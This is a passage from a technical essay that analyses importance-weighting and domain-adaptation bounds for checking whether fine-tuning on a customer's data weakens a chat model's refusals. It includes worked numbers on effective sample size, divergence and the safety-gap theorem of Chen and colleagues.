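A language model converts a text into a vector of perhaps several hundred or thousand numbers, which can reflect meaning as well as vocabulary. The provider can estimate the ratio between the vectors of the reference and those of the customer's data using any of the methods above. In a preliminary test, Xie and colleagues replaced DSIR's counts with vectors of 384 numbers and fitted a probability model to each collection of vectors. They then trained models from scratch on the selected text and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average score was 81.4 with vectors, 82.3 with counts and 80.3 with random selection. Richer features therefore don't always give better weights, although Xie and colleagues thought their pipeline could be improved.

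Another option is to compute the features with the model being trained. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights for every small batch of training data, because the model's representations change as it learns. It takes the features either from a hidden layer or from the loss. If the loss is the only feature, a refusal and a harmful answer that both have a loss of 30 nats are indistinguishable. If the features come from a hidden layer, the derivation of the weights assumes that the transformation is invertible, meaning that the original input can be recovered from the features. This is usually not possible when a vector compresses a long text.

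The weights cannot reflect anything the features discard. Under covariate shift, this is harmless if the features keep everything in the request that bears on the answer, a condition Jiao and colleagues call sufficiency. Features that dropped a customer's writing style could still be sufficient, but not if they also dropped the difference between a question about household cleaning and one about poison gas.

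Their main theorem describes what sufficiency gives under covariate shift. Besides a sufficient representation, it assumes weights between fixed positive limits, and smooth relationships between the representation and both the weights and the answers. It then bounds the excess loss, which is how far the trained predictor's loss on the target exceeds the lowest possible. If n examples are available for each stage and β measures smoothness, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

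n^(−β/(2β + d)),

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. If the weights came from the original data, the much larger number of dimensions there would take the place of d.

Even a large improvement can leave the bound useless for language models. Take β = 2, which roughly means that the relationships are twice differentiable. With 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes 2⁷, or 128, times as much data. With the 384 dimensions in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, it takes 2¹⁹⁴ times as much. These are upper bounds, and the true error may fall much faster, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

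The theorem also covers only yes-or-no labels, and Jiao and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, medical and other tables, and images, but not on text. On images, the method did well with randomly initialized networks. With pretrained networks, it was less accurate than every listed competitor on three of four targets in one comparison. Fine-tuning a chat model also starts from a pretrained network, so this result is a reason for caution.

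### How an error in the weights reaches the loss

Suppose the provider uses estimated weights v in place of w. If overlap holds, the error in the average weighted loss is

E_P[v · ℓ] − E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[(v − w) · ℓ].

If the loss always lies between 0 and L, the size of this error is at most L · E_P|v − w|, the maximum loss times the average absolute error in the weights. If the estimated weights average 1, as the true ones do, the limit is half as large, because the overestimates and underestimates must have equal totals.

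The classifier that gave refusals a probability of 0.95 shows how much this can matter. It assigns them a weight of 95 instead of 50. If it gets everything else right, the weights after rescaling to average 1 are 65.5 for refusals and 0.348 for the rest, with an average error of 0.31. If no loss exceeds 30 nats, the weighted loss can be wrong by at most ½ × 30 × 0.31, or about 4.7 nats. With losses of 2 nats on refusals and 30 on everything else, the weighted loss is 11.7 nats when the true value is 16. This error of 4.3 nats is close to the limit and nearly as large as the 5-nat rise the provider hoped to detect in case B.

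Before rescaling, the weights averaged 1.45 over the customer's data. This was a warning sign, because true weights must average 1. Providers should check this average before they normalise, but passing the check proves little, since setting every weight to 1 would also pass.

The provider can't compute the average error in the weights because it doesn't know w. Jiao and colleagues bound this error using the classifier's excess log-loss, which is how far its average log-loss on an equal mixture of P and Q exceeds the lowest possible. If all weights lie between 1/100 and 100, their inequality limits the average error to about 2,020 times the square root of the excess. The faulty classifier's excess is only about 0.0008 nats, which gives a limit of 58. The actual average error in the weights, before rescaling, is 0.45. Two sets of non-negative weights that each average 1 can't differ by more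 than 2 on average, so a limit of 58 adds no information. For the limit to fall below 2, the excess would have to be less than about a millionth of a nat.

Estimating the weights better doesn't help with information that the features leave out. For an insufficient representation, Jiao and colleagues add a second term to the bound, which grows with the average difference between the answer probabilities under P and Q for examples with the same representation. If the features describe only the request, and the customer's data contain an answer to every harmful request that is refused in the reference, this difference is 1 for each of those requests, even when the weights are exactly right for the features.

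## How many examples still count after weighting?

Even if the provider knows every weight exactly, the weighted loss is only correct on average across possible datasets. The provider has one set of 5,000 examples, and the weighted loss on that set can be far from the average. In case B, 50 refusals carry half the weight, so a few unusual ones could move the estimate more than hundreds of unusual support tickets could.

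### Variance and effective sample size

The variance of the weighted loss measures how far a single result tends to stray. For a fixed model and n independent examples from P, it is

(1/n) · ( E_P[w² · ℓ²] − E_Q[ℓ]² ).

Applying the change-of-measure identity removes one factor of w, so the first term becomes E_Q[w · ℓ²]. The examples with the largest weights therefore contribute most of the noise.

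In case B after the harmful fine-tuning, the loss is 12 nats on refusals and 30 on everything else. The first term is 0.5 × 50 × 12² + 0.5 × 0.505 × 30² = 3,600 + 227, and 94% of it comes from the refusals. Subtracting 21² and dividing by 5,000 gives a variance of 0.68, or a standard error of 0.82 nats. With 5,000 examples drawn directly from Q, the standard error would be 0.13. All of the noise here comes from the number of refusals, which would vary by about 7 either way between samples of 5,000.

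Practitioners often summarise the weights in a number that doesn't depend on the losses. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, and suppose that every loss has the same variance σ² whatever its weight. The weighted average then has variance σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², whereas N equally weighted examples would give σ²/N. The two are equal when N is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which is the effective sample size. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on weighting small and unbalanced datasets, traces this form to survey sampling and importance sampling.

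In case A, the weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to 5,556, so the effective sample size is 4,500, which is the number of harmless examples, as it should be. In case B, the squares add up to about 126,000 and the effective sample size is 198. The provider's estimate from 5,000 examples is then about as noisy as one from 198 examples drawn from the reference distribution.

Even 198 is too high a count if the provider mainly cares about refusals, because half of the weight falls on only 50 distinct refusals. If their losses vary with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average loss on refusals has a standard error of 10/√50, or 1.4 nats, and no choice of weights can reduce it. In training with batches of 32 examples, 72% of the batches would contain no refusals, and the others would contain at least one with a weight of 50. Resampling in proportion to the weights evens out the batches,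 but each refusal then appears about 50 times in every 5,000 draws.

In case C, the effective sample size is undefined because half of the reference has no weights. A provider who applies the formula anyway gets an n_eff of 5,000, the highest possible value, because every example in the file has weight 0.5. The formula uses only the examples in the file, so the result doesn't reflect the missing half of the reference.

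As the sample grows, Maia Polo and Vicente prove, the effective share n_eff/n approaches 1/d₂, where

d₂ = E_P[w²] = E_Q[w].

The natural logarithm of d₂ is the second-order Rényi divergence of Q from P, which is related to the KL divergence but gives more importance to large weights. The variance of the weights is d₂ − 1. The value of d₂ is 1.11 in case A and 25.25 in case B. It is infinite in case C, so this population version does reflect the missing refusals.

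### Bounds for one model and for many

The simplest bound of Cortes and colleagues depends only on the largest weight, M, and gave a margin of 0.96 in case B. They also prove a bound that takes account of how rare the large weights are. For one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and known weights no larger than M, the true loss on Q exceeds the weighted loss by at most

2M · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 · d₂ · ln(1/δ) / n ),

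with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the two terms in case B are 0.02 and 0.17, for a total of 0.19. In case A the total is 0.037, slightly worse than the 0.021 from the simpler bound, because the weights there are almost equal and the refinement gains nothing.

With a margin of 0.19, a provider still learns little about refusals. Let the loss be 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Harmful requests make up only half of Q, so a margin of 0.19 across Q corresponds to 0.39 across the harmful requests. A provider who ignored the weights and looked only at the 50 harmful requests would get a smaller margin of 0.17 from the standard bound for an unweighted average. Even if the model refused all 50, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model complies with fewer than 5.8% of such requests.

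Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with d₂. If the set of candidate models includes one with loss 1 everywhere, then with at least some fixed probability, the largest error over the set is at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)). In case B this is 0.035, so the upper bound may be too high by a factor of about five, but no proof could remove the effect of uneven weights.

The bound changes far more when the provider trains the model on the weighted examples. It must then hold for every model that training could have produced, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln|H| + ln(1/δ), where |H| is the number of those models. Many providers freeze the original parameters and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. An adapter with ten million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 111 million. For a loss that can't exceed 1, the error term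 is about 740,000 in case B and about 16,700 in case A. Without any weights, the standard bound for a finite set of models still gives an error term of 105. Uneven weights make the bound worse, but it would be vacuous even without them because 105 is far above the largest possible loss.

These bounds also need a largest weight, which may not exist. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and means 0.05 standard deviations apart. They are nearly identical, yet their density ratio grows without limit in the tail. The enormous weights belong to values that are improbable under both distributions, and d₂ is only 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues therefore prove a bound that needs only a finite d₂:

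2^(5/4) · √d₂ · [ (p · ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and p is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the set of models is. Even with p = 1, which describes a far simpler set than any language model's, the bound in case B is 1.34 and therefore vacuous. If every weight were 1, the bound would become vacuous by p = 100.

d₂ can also be infinite. For two bell curves, it is finite only if the training data's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested values above and below this limit in a classification task with 5,000 training points. At 75% the weighted classifier learned the task, but at 30% its error stayed close to the 50% of random guessing.

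### Can compression rescue the bounds?

Counting every possible adapter is wasteful if training ends with one that has a short description. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, build on this idea. The researcher fixes a code for models before seeing the data, and a model that takes C bits to write down pays only for those bits. For a loss with range Δ, the margin is

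Δ · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound applies however the model was produced, even if it was chosen using the same examples, provided that those examples are independent draws.

Log-loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues bound the loss of a slightly altered model. They mix the original model's prediction for each token with a small share α of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which keeps the average loss per token at or below ln(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the limit is 13.1 nats. The same mixing would work for a weighted loss, but at this range the margin of 0.19 in case B becomes about 2.5 nats per token.

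Lotfi and colleagues used the method to train compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. For the version with 124 million parameters, they proved that the loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token, where random guessing gives 15.62. The compressed model performed worse than the ordinary one, with a measured loss of 10.53 bits compared with 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), treats tokens instead of documents as the data and reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

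Fine-tuning suits this approach better than training from scratch, because the code needs to describe only the change to the model. Lamb and colleagues tested how short this description must be for their safety judges. With LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, every bound was vacuous, even on a dataset of 300,567 examples. The descriptions were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long, and the formula above gives a margin of 0.96 for the shortest. They then reduced the adapter to as little as one 2-bit number per layer, plus a single scale shared by all the layers, which came to 80 bits for a judge with 8 billion parameters. These smaller adapters gave non-vacuous bounds with as few as 792 examples. On the largest dataset, the upper bounds on the error rate were between 17% and 23%, although the judges' error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA.

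*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives similar guarantees for models that generate answers. The models were fine-tuned on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and their guaranteed accuracies were within 6 to 11% of the measured ones. Refusal also depends on what a model generates, so a similar bound on harmful compliance seems possible if a reliable judge scores the answers.

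None of these bounds allows for weighted examples. For a different target distribution, Zhu and colleagues require a separate labelled sample from it, which amounts to an ordinary test on held-out data. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to the provider's problem. It proves a bound for fine-tuning on weighted records of multi-step tasks, with the effective sample size in place of the number of records. But the theorem assumes the weights are fixed, while the method learns them. It also bounds how long a model takes to finish a task, and the weights aren't density ratios towards a safe reference.

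A provider can combine the two kinds of bound by replacing ln|H| in Cortes and colleagues' formula for many models with the term for the length of an adapter's description. The last two rows of the table show how much this length matters.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 4,500 | 198 |
| d₂ | 1.11 | 25.25 |
| Error term for one fixed model | 0.037 | 0.19 |
| Error term for an 80-bit adapter | 0.18 | 1.27 |
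| Error term for ten million 16-bit parameters | about 16,700 | about 740,000 |

An 80-bit adapter would have a meaningful guarantee in case A. In case B, the uneven weights make the guarantee vacuous even for an adapter this small. Reducing its error term to 0.2 would take about 106,000 examples, including roughly 1,060 refusals. 80 bits may also not be enough to teach a chat model a customer's task, since Lamb and colleagues started from judges that were already good at judging.

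Some evidence from image data suggests that weighting and this style of proof work well together. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz (2023) found that all the existing bounds tested were vacuous for neural networks. Combining them with PAC-Bayes analysis, which includes the compression bounds, improved them greatly. The tightest bound that could be estimated used importance weighting, but it requires overlap.

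### Why long texts use up the examples

Case B is mild because P and Q differ only in how often refusals occur. If the wording differs too, every token can add to the spread of the weights. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that the effective share never rises when the weights account for more features, so lengthening a text cannot raise it.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show how large a sample the weights require. They prove that about exp(KL(Q‖P)) examples are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under Q. Their upper bound makes this precise. With exp(KL + t) examples, the average error is at most

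( e^(−t/4) + 2 · √(probability under Q that ln w exceeds KL + t/2) )

times the root mean square of the loss under Q. In the other direction, with exp(KL − t) examples, the average of the weights themselves is likely to fall well short of 1. Dividing the weights by their sum doesn't remove the threshold.

KL divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose P and Q differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, so a typical token of a reference text is roughly 1.1 times as likely under Q as under P. For 100-token texts, the divergence is 10 nats, and the provider needs about 22,000 examples. For 300-token texts, which is an ordinary length for an answer, the divergence is 30 nats, and the provider needs about 10.7 trillion examples. No customer has that many.

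The effective sample size gives an even worse figure. The logarithm of a text's weight is a sum over its tokens, so it is approximately normally distributed if the tokens are roughly independent. If its variance is s², its mean must be −s²/2 for the weights to average 1 under P, and a standard calculation then gives d₂ = exp(s²). The effective share is therefore exp(−s²), while KL(Q‖P) is only s²/2. At 100 tokens and a KL divergence of 10 nats, s² is 20 and the effective share is about 1 in 485 million, so 22,000 examples have an effective sample size far below one.

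The two measures disagree because they treat rare, very large weights differently. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the influence of the largest ones (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026). The second moment, d₂, averages the weights under Q. In the example with s² = 20, half of d₂ comes from texts with weights above e³⁰, which make up about four in a million reference texts. If a sample misses them, an estimate of a bounded loss hardly changes, so the typical error can be small while the mean squared error is enormous. The paper also notes that exp(KL) never exceeds d₂ and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

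Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin-like choices. If a text has 100 independent tokens of two kinds, and one kind has probability 0.5 under P and 0.7 under Q, the KL threshold is about 3,700 examples, but a provider who went by the variance would require 2.8 million. The KL threshold is therefore the better guide to whether weighting can work at all. However, the bounds of Cortes and colleagues depend on d₂, so a provider who wants the guarantee those bounds give has to meet the stricter requirement.

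By either measure, a sample of 5,000 is far too small for the 300-token texts. If the weights are log-normal, the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that their average, which should be 1, falls below one half in at least 83% of such samples. The provider would then underestimate the loss on Q because the file lacks the texts that contribute most to it.

For rare failures, the requirement applies to the failures alone. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the probability of a rare event to within a small percentage of its true value takes about exp(KL) examples, where the divergence is measured from P to the part of Q where the event occurs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the result in this form. Suppose that in case B the model complies with 1% of harmful requests. These failures are 1 in 10,000 examples under P, so the threshold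 is 10,000 examples. A file of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no failures.

These problems are hard to detect from the data. A common check is to estimate the variance from the same weighted sample, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this estimate will eventually be small whether or not the weighted average is accurate. With few examples, the sample usually contains none of the large weights that would reveal the problem. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. The share is about 0.0002 in case A, well below the threshold, and right at the threshold in case B. But they also describe an example in which this check misses the problem, and fine-tuning data could easily resemble it. If refusals occurred once in a million of the customer's examples, a file of 5,000 would almost certainly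 contain none. All its weights would then be equal, and both the largest share and the effective sample size would look perfect, as in case C.

### Trading variance for bias

A provider with too few effective examples can make the weights more even, but this usually changes which distribution the weighted data resemble. Any guarantee for the altered weights v then applies to the distribution proportional to v · P, not to Q.

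Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. In case B with a limit of 10, each refusal has weight 10 and every other example keeps its weight of 0.505. The 50 refusals then contribute 500 to a total of 3,000, so they make up 16.7% of the altered reference instead of 50%. The effective sample size rises from 198 to 1,437, and the error term for one fixed model falls from 0.19 to 0.07. However, because harmful requests are now only a sixth of the reference, the margin for those requests alone rises from 0.39 to 0.43.

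Clipping also makes the damage that the provider hoped to detect harder to distinguish from noise. When the loss on refusals rises from 2 to 12 nats, the loss on Q rises by 5 nats, but the loss on the clipped reference rises by only 1.7 nats. Clipping reduces the standard error of the normalised estimate after fine-tuning from 0.64 to 0.36 nats, which is a smaller proportional drop.

The experiments of Cortes and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their classification task, capping the largest weights made no difference until they capped the top 1%, and then performance only got worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging within each group did better in the same task, and the model learned faster than with the exact weights. With only one group, this method is the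 same as ordinary unweighted training.

Estimation error is still a good reason to avoid large weights. When the weights come from a classifier, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) show in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* that their mean squared error is at most (M + 1)⁴ times that of the classifier's probabilities, where M is the largest weight. That factor is about 6.8 million if M is 50 and about 15,000 if M is 10. A provider could therefore settle from the start for a reference with 10% refusals. The exact weights would then be 10 for refusals and 0.91 for everything else, and no clipping would be necessary.

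Tempering raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes it as the alternative to collecting more examples, because it brings the target closer to the data. In case B, taking the square roots of the weights gives 7.07 and 0.71, which produce an effective sample size of 2,998 and a reference with 9.1% refusals. Long texts require drastic tempering. In the log-normal example with 100 tokens, the power 1/4 raises the effective share from 1 in 485 million to 29%. But the altered reference differs from the customer's data by only 0.6 nats, down from 10, so the provider gives up nearly all of the intended change.

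Selection, which gives every example a weight of 0 or 1, can be just as weak. Keeping the top 4,000 examples gives an effective sample size of 4,000 but hardly changes the share of refusals. Raising that share to half would mean keeping only 100 examples, which is fewer than the effective sample size of 198 from weighting the whole file.

| Treatment in case B | Refusals in the resulting reference | Effective sample size | Distinct refusals |
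|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 50% | 198 | 50 |
| Weights clipped at 10 | 16.7% | 1,437 | 50 |
| Square roots of the weights | 9.1% | 2,998 | 50 |
| Top 4,000 examples | 1.25% | 4,000 | 50 |
| 50 refusals and 50 other examples | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| No weights | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |

The effective sample size is highest when the data is left unweighted, so a provider shouldn't maximise it. It is useful only for comparing ways of reaching the same reference distribution.

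Self-normalising, which divides the weights by their sum, keeps Q as the target. It introduces a bias in a finite sample, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. Cortes and colleagues prove that normalised and ordinary weights are close with high probability if d₂ is finite. Normalising doesn't always reduce the noise. In case B, it lowers the standard error from 0.82 to 0.64 when the loss on refusals is 12 nats, but raises it from 0.12 to 1.0 when that loss is 2 nats. The increase occurs because an extra refusal with a small loss adds little to the weighted sum, but after normalising it also takes weight away from examples with a loss of 30.

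When the groups are as clear as in case B, the provider can reduce the standard error by averaging the loss separately on refusals and on everything else, then giving each average half the weight. The balance between the groups then no longer depends on the number of refusals in the file. Almost all the remaining error comes from variation among the 50 refusals, which, with a standard deviation of 10 nats, contributes 0.7 nats to the standard error.

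Another method reduces the noise without changing the target. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) point out in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* that when P and Q are far apart, most density ratios shrink towards zero and a few become huge, even if the provider knows the ratios exactly. They therefore apply the weights to prediction errors rather than to the full quantity of interest. Adapted to the provider's problem, the method fits a formula to predict each example's loss, averages the predictions over a reference sample, and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the customer's data. If the provider fits the formula on separate data, the predictions cancel on average, so the estimate remains unbiased even when they are poor. When the predictions are good, the large weights multiply only small errors. In case B with 1,000 reference examples, predictions that are typically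 2 nats off would lower the standard error from 0.82 to about 0.32 nats.

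## What do domain-adaptation bounds say about a fine-tuned language model?

The bounds on importance weighting assume that the customer's data cover the reference and that the provider knows the weights. The theory of domain adaptation deals with cases where either assumption fails. A model learns from one distribution, the source, and has to perform on another, the target, which may differ from the source in any way. Here the source is the customer's data P, with or without weights, and the target is the safe reference Q.

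### Source error, divergence and joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for models that give yes-or-no answers. To use it, the provider has to reduce the problem to whether the model refuses a request or answers it. An error is then a request on which the model's decision differs from the one in the data. For every model in a given class,

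error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ · d(P, Q) + J.

Training reduces the error on P. The divergence term, ½ · d(P, Q), is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on requests from P and how often they disagree on requests from Q. It never exceeds the total variation distance between P and Q, and the provider can estimate it without knowing the right decisions. J is the joint error, the lowest sum of the errors on P and Q that a single model can achieve.

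The proof compares the trained model with the joint model, which is the one that achieves J. If the trained model is wrong on a request from Q, either the joint model is also wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q is at most ½ · d(P, Q) higher than on P, and on P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

J is large when the customer's data contain answers to requests that are paired with refusals in the reference distribution. No model can both answer and refuse the same request, so each such request adds to J the smaller of its probabilities under P and Q. Take the version of case A in which refusals of the 500 harmful requests make up half of Q, and suppose the model fits its training data perfectly.

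| Weights | Error on the training data | Divergence term | J | Bound on the error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| On requests alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On requests and answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Half of Q consists of harmful requests, so an error of 0.5 means that the model answers all of them. The model does this in the first two rows because it has learned to answer these requests. Weighting on requests removes the divergence but raises J by the same amount. Weighting on pairs removes the harmful examples, so the weighted data contain no harmful requests and the bound doesn't limit how the model behaves on them. If 50 of the 500 harmful requests came with refusals, weighting on pairs would bring every term to zero.

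With real data, the terms are usually too large to be useful. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise positive Amazon reviews of one type of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. They estimated the divergence by training another classifier to tell the two types of review apart. The classifiers made more errors when the estimated divergence was larger, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs the estimated divergence alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing. The theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a sample. The researchers left this out because their samples were large, but with 5,000 reviews of each type and 1,600 features, it comes to 9.7. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for the full bound to give meaningful numbers.

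Another of their theorems covers weighted mixtures of several sources. In case B, the refusals can be one source and everything else the other. With exact weights, the divergence and J are both zero, which leaves only the error from having a finite sample:

4 · √( (0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99) · (v · ln(2m) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Here m is the number of examples and v is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of yes-or-no models. The first bracket is 25.25, the same as d₂ in the importance-weighting bounds, so uneven weights carry the same penalty in this theory. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the expression exceeds 1 once v reaches 3, the VC dimension of linear classifiers with two features.

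Log-loss causes a further difficulty because the proof relies on the triangle inequality, which classification errors satisfy but log-loss doesn't. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced a different distance between distributions, the discrepancy, to handle a wider range of losses.

### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Mansour and colleagues also proposed weighting the source requests to resemble the target requests as closely as possible. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked whether this or any other method could avoid the divergence and the joint error in the bound. In their setting, the learner sees source requests with the right decisions, but target requests without them. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small J.

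A small divergence and a small J together are enough for learning to succeed. The theorems show that covariate shift can't replace either of them. For every learning algorithm and every sample size, there is a problem that satisfies covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions, but where the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of a target error rate of 50% or more.

The proofs construct two versions of the target that look identical to the learner but require opposite decisions. In one of the underlying examples, requests are points on a line, and each model answers on one side of a cut-off and refuses on the other. The source occupies the odd positions, where the correct decision is always to answer, and the target occupies the even positions, where it is always to refuse. With many closely spaced points, the divergence is close to zero because no cut-off separates odd from even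 positions. Covariate shift also holds, because no position occurs in both distributions and so none has two different correct decisions. Yet a model that fits the source perfectly is wrong on nearly all of the target.

Two people rarely type exactly the same request, so a customer's fine-tuning file and a reference dataset may have no requests in common. The assumption that identical requests get identical answers is then true, but it gives no information about new requests. A theorem for text would also have to assume that similar requests get similar answers, and specify what counts as similar.

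Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also construct a pair of problems to test weighting on requests. Source requests are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right decision in the source is to refuse between 0.7 and 0.9 and answer elsewhere. A model can again use only one cut-off, answering below it and refusing above it. Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only on the 10% of requests above 0.9. All the target requests lie above 0.9, so weighting on requests emphasizes that region, where the right decision in the source is to answer, and moves the cut-off to 1. The learner has the same data in both problems, which differ only in the right decision for target requests. Weighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero if that decision is to answer, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if it is to refuse.

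The harmful version breaks covariate shift, and so does a customer's file with compliant answers to requests that the reference refuses. The theorems themselves use a construction that restores covariate shift by placing source and target on alternating points within the region. Overlap would not help either, because giving each missing point a tiny probability under the source leaves the examples essentially unchanged.

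Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, the total number of examples needed for learning grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

These worst-case results prove that each algorithm fails on some problem, but they don't show that it fails on ordinary fine-tuning data. They also don't apply to a learner who has the right decisions for the target. A safe reference contains both requests and refusals. The theorems therefore apply to a provider who uses only the requests, but not to one who also uses the refusals to compute the weights or who trains on the refusals directly.

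### Adding safety data as a penalty

If the provider trains on the reference as well as the customer's data, the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues improves. When α is the reference's share of the training objective, the combined error and the error on Q differ by at most (1 − α) times the sum of the divergence term and J. For any row of the table above, this is at most 0.25 with α = 1/2. Ben-David and colleagues also calculate the best α for values close to those in their review data, and find that once there are 3,130 labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source, however large the source is.

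A provider can't ignore the customer's data, because the customer is paying for a model that has learned from it. Chen and colleagues therefore give separate bounds for safety and for the customer's task. In their main set-up, the developer has not released the original safety data, so the provider uses another safety dataset, the proxy, in its place. Fine-tuning minimises

(average log-loss on the customer's data) + λ · (average log-loss on the proxy),

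where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 the two datasets count equally.

Their first theorem bounds the safety alignment gap, the model's excess log-loss on the original safety data. This is the same as the average KL divergence of the original answers from the model's. Chen and colleagues state the theorem without constants, but their proof supplies them. If C is a limit on the log-loss of any answer, then the gap is at most

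2C/λ + 4C · (total variation between the original and proxy requests) + 4C · (average total variation between the original and proxy answers) + (average KL divergence of the original answers from the proxy's).

The proof splits the gap into three differences.

1. **The model's loss on the original data minus its loss on the proxy.** It is the same model in both terms, so only the data differ. If no loss exceeds C, the difference is at most 2C times the sum of the two total variations in the bound.
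2. **The model's loss on the proxy minus the lowest possible loss there.** The trained model minimises the combined objective, so it does at least as well on that objective as a model that reproduces the proxy's answers perfectly. Any excess loss on the proxy must therefore buy a lower loss on the customer's data. Chen and colleagues limit that saving to 2C, and the excess to 2C/λ.
3. **The lowest possible loss on the proxy minus the lowest possible loss on the original data.** The change of data adds another 2C times the total variations. The KL term is the cost of predicting the original answers with a model that is ideal for the proxy.

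### Putting numbers into the theorem

The theorem, as Chen and colleagues printed it in March 2025, assumes that the log-probability of every answer is at most C. Every model satisfies this with C = 0, because a log-probability is never above zero. The penalty term would then vanish, and the theorem would falsely guarantee a gap of zero at any strength when the proxy is perfect. The proof actually uses a limit of C on the absolute value of the log-probability, which means that no answer may have a probability below e^(−C).

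Suppose C is 500 nats for a 50-token answer, or 10 nats per token. This allows an average token probability as low as 1 in 22,000. Even so, the bound can hold only for answers that occur in the data. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about e⁵¹⁹ possible 50-token answers, and they can't all have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ or more.

With λ = 1, the penalty term alone is 2 × 500/1 = 1,000 nats. No loss exceeds 500 nats, so the gap can't either, and the bound is vacuous unless λ is above 2, even with a perfect proxy. Reducing the penalty term to 0.02 nats requires λ = 50,000, at which the customer's data make up 0.002% of the objective. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applies the theorem to safety data that the model generates. Its default mixture contains 10% safety data, which corresponds to λ = 0.11 and a penalty term of 9,000 nats.

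The terms for an imperfect proxy are also hard to keep small. Each 0.01 of total variation, in requests or in answers, adds 20 nats to the bound. Two teams who write refusals for the same request will rarely choose the same 50 tokens, so the average total variation between their answers could be close to 1, which would add almost 2,000 nats. Because log-loss is never negative, a more careful proof can halve all of these constants, but the terms would still be hard to keep small.

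The true gap can be much smaller. Suppose the proxy is perfect and consists of refusals of the 500 harmful requests in case A, which the customer's data answer. Suppose also that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact minimum. For each harmful request, the model then mixes refusal and compliance in proportion to their weight in the objective, which is λ for refusals and 0.1 for compliant answers. It refuses with probability λ/(λ + 0.1), and the gap is

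ln(1 + 0.1/λ).

At λ = 1 the gap is 0.095 nats, compared with a bound of 1,000. Reducing the gap to 0.02 nats takes a λ of about 5, whereas the bound would require 50,000. For large λ the gap is close to 0.1/λ, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, as in the theorem, but the theorem's constant is 10,000 times too large. If the customer's data contain no harmful requests, the gap in this idealised model is zero for any λ above zero.

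The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing choices than for certifying a model. It gives good reasons to prefer a higher penalty and a proxy close to the original data, but it doesn't give a threshold at which a model becomes safe enough. Even the comparisons are between upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

### Capability and distance from the aligned model

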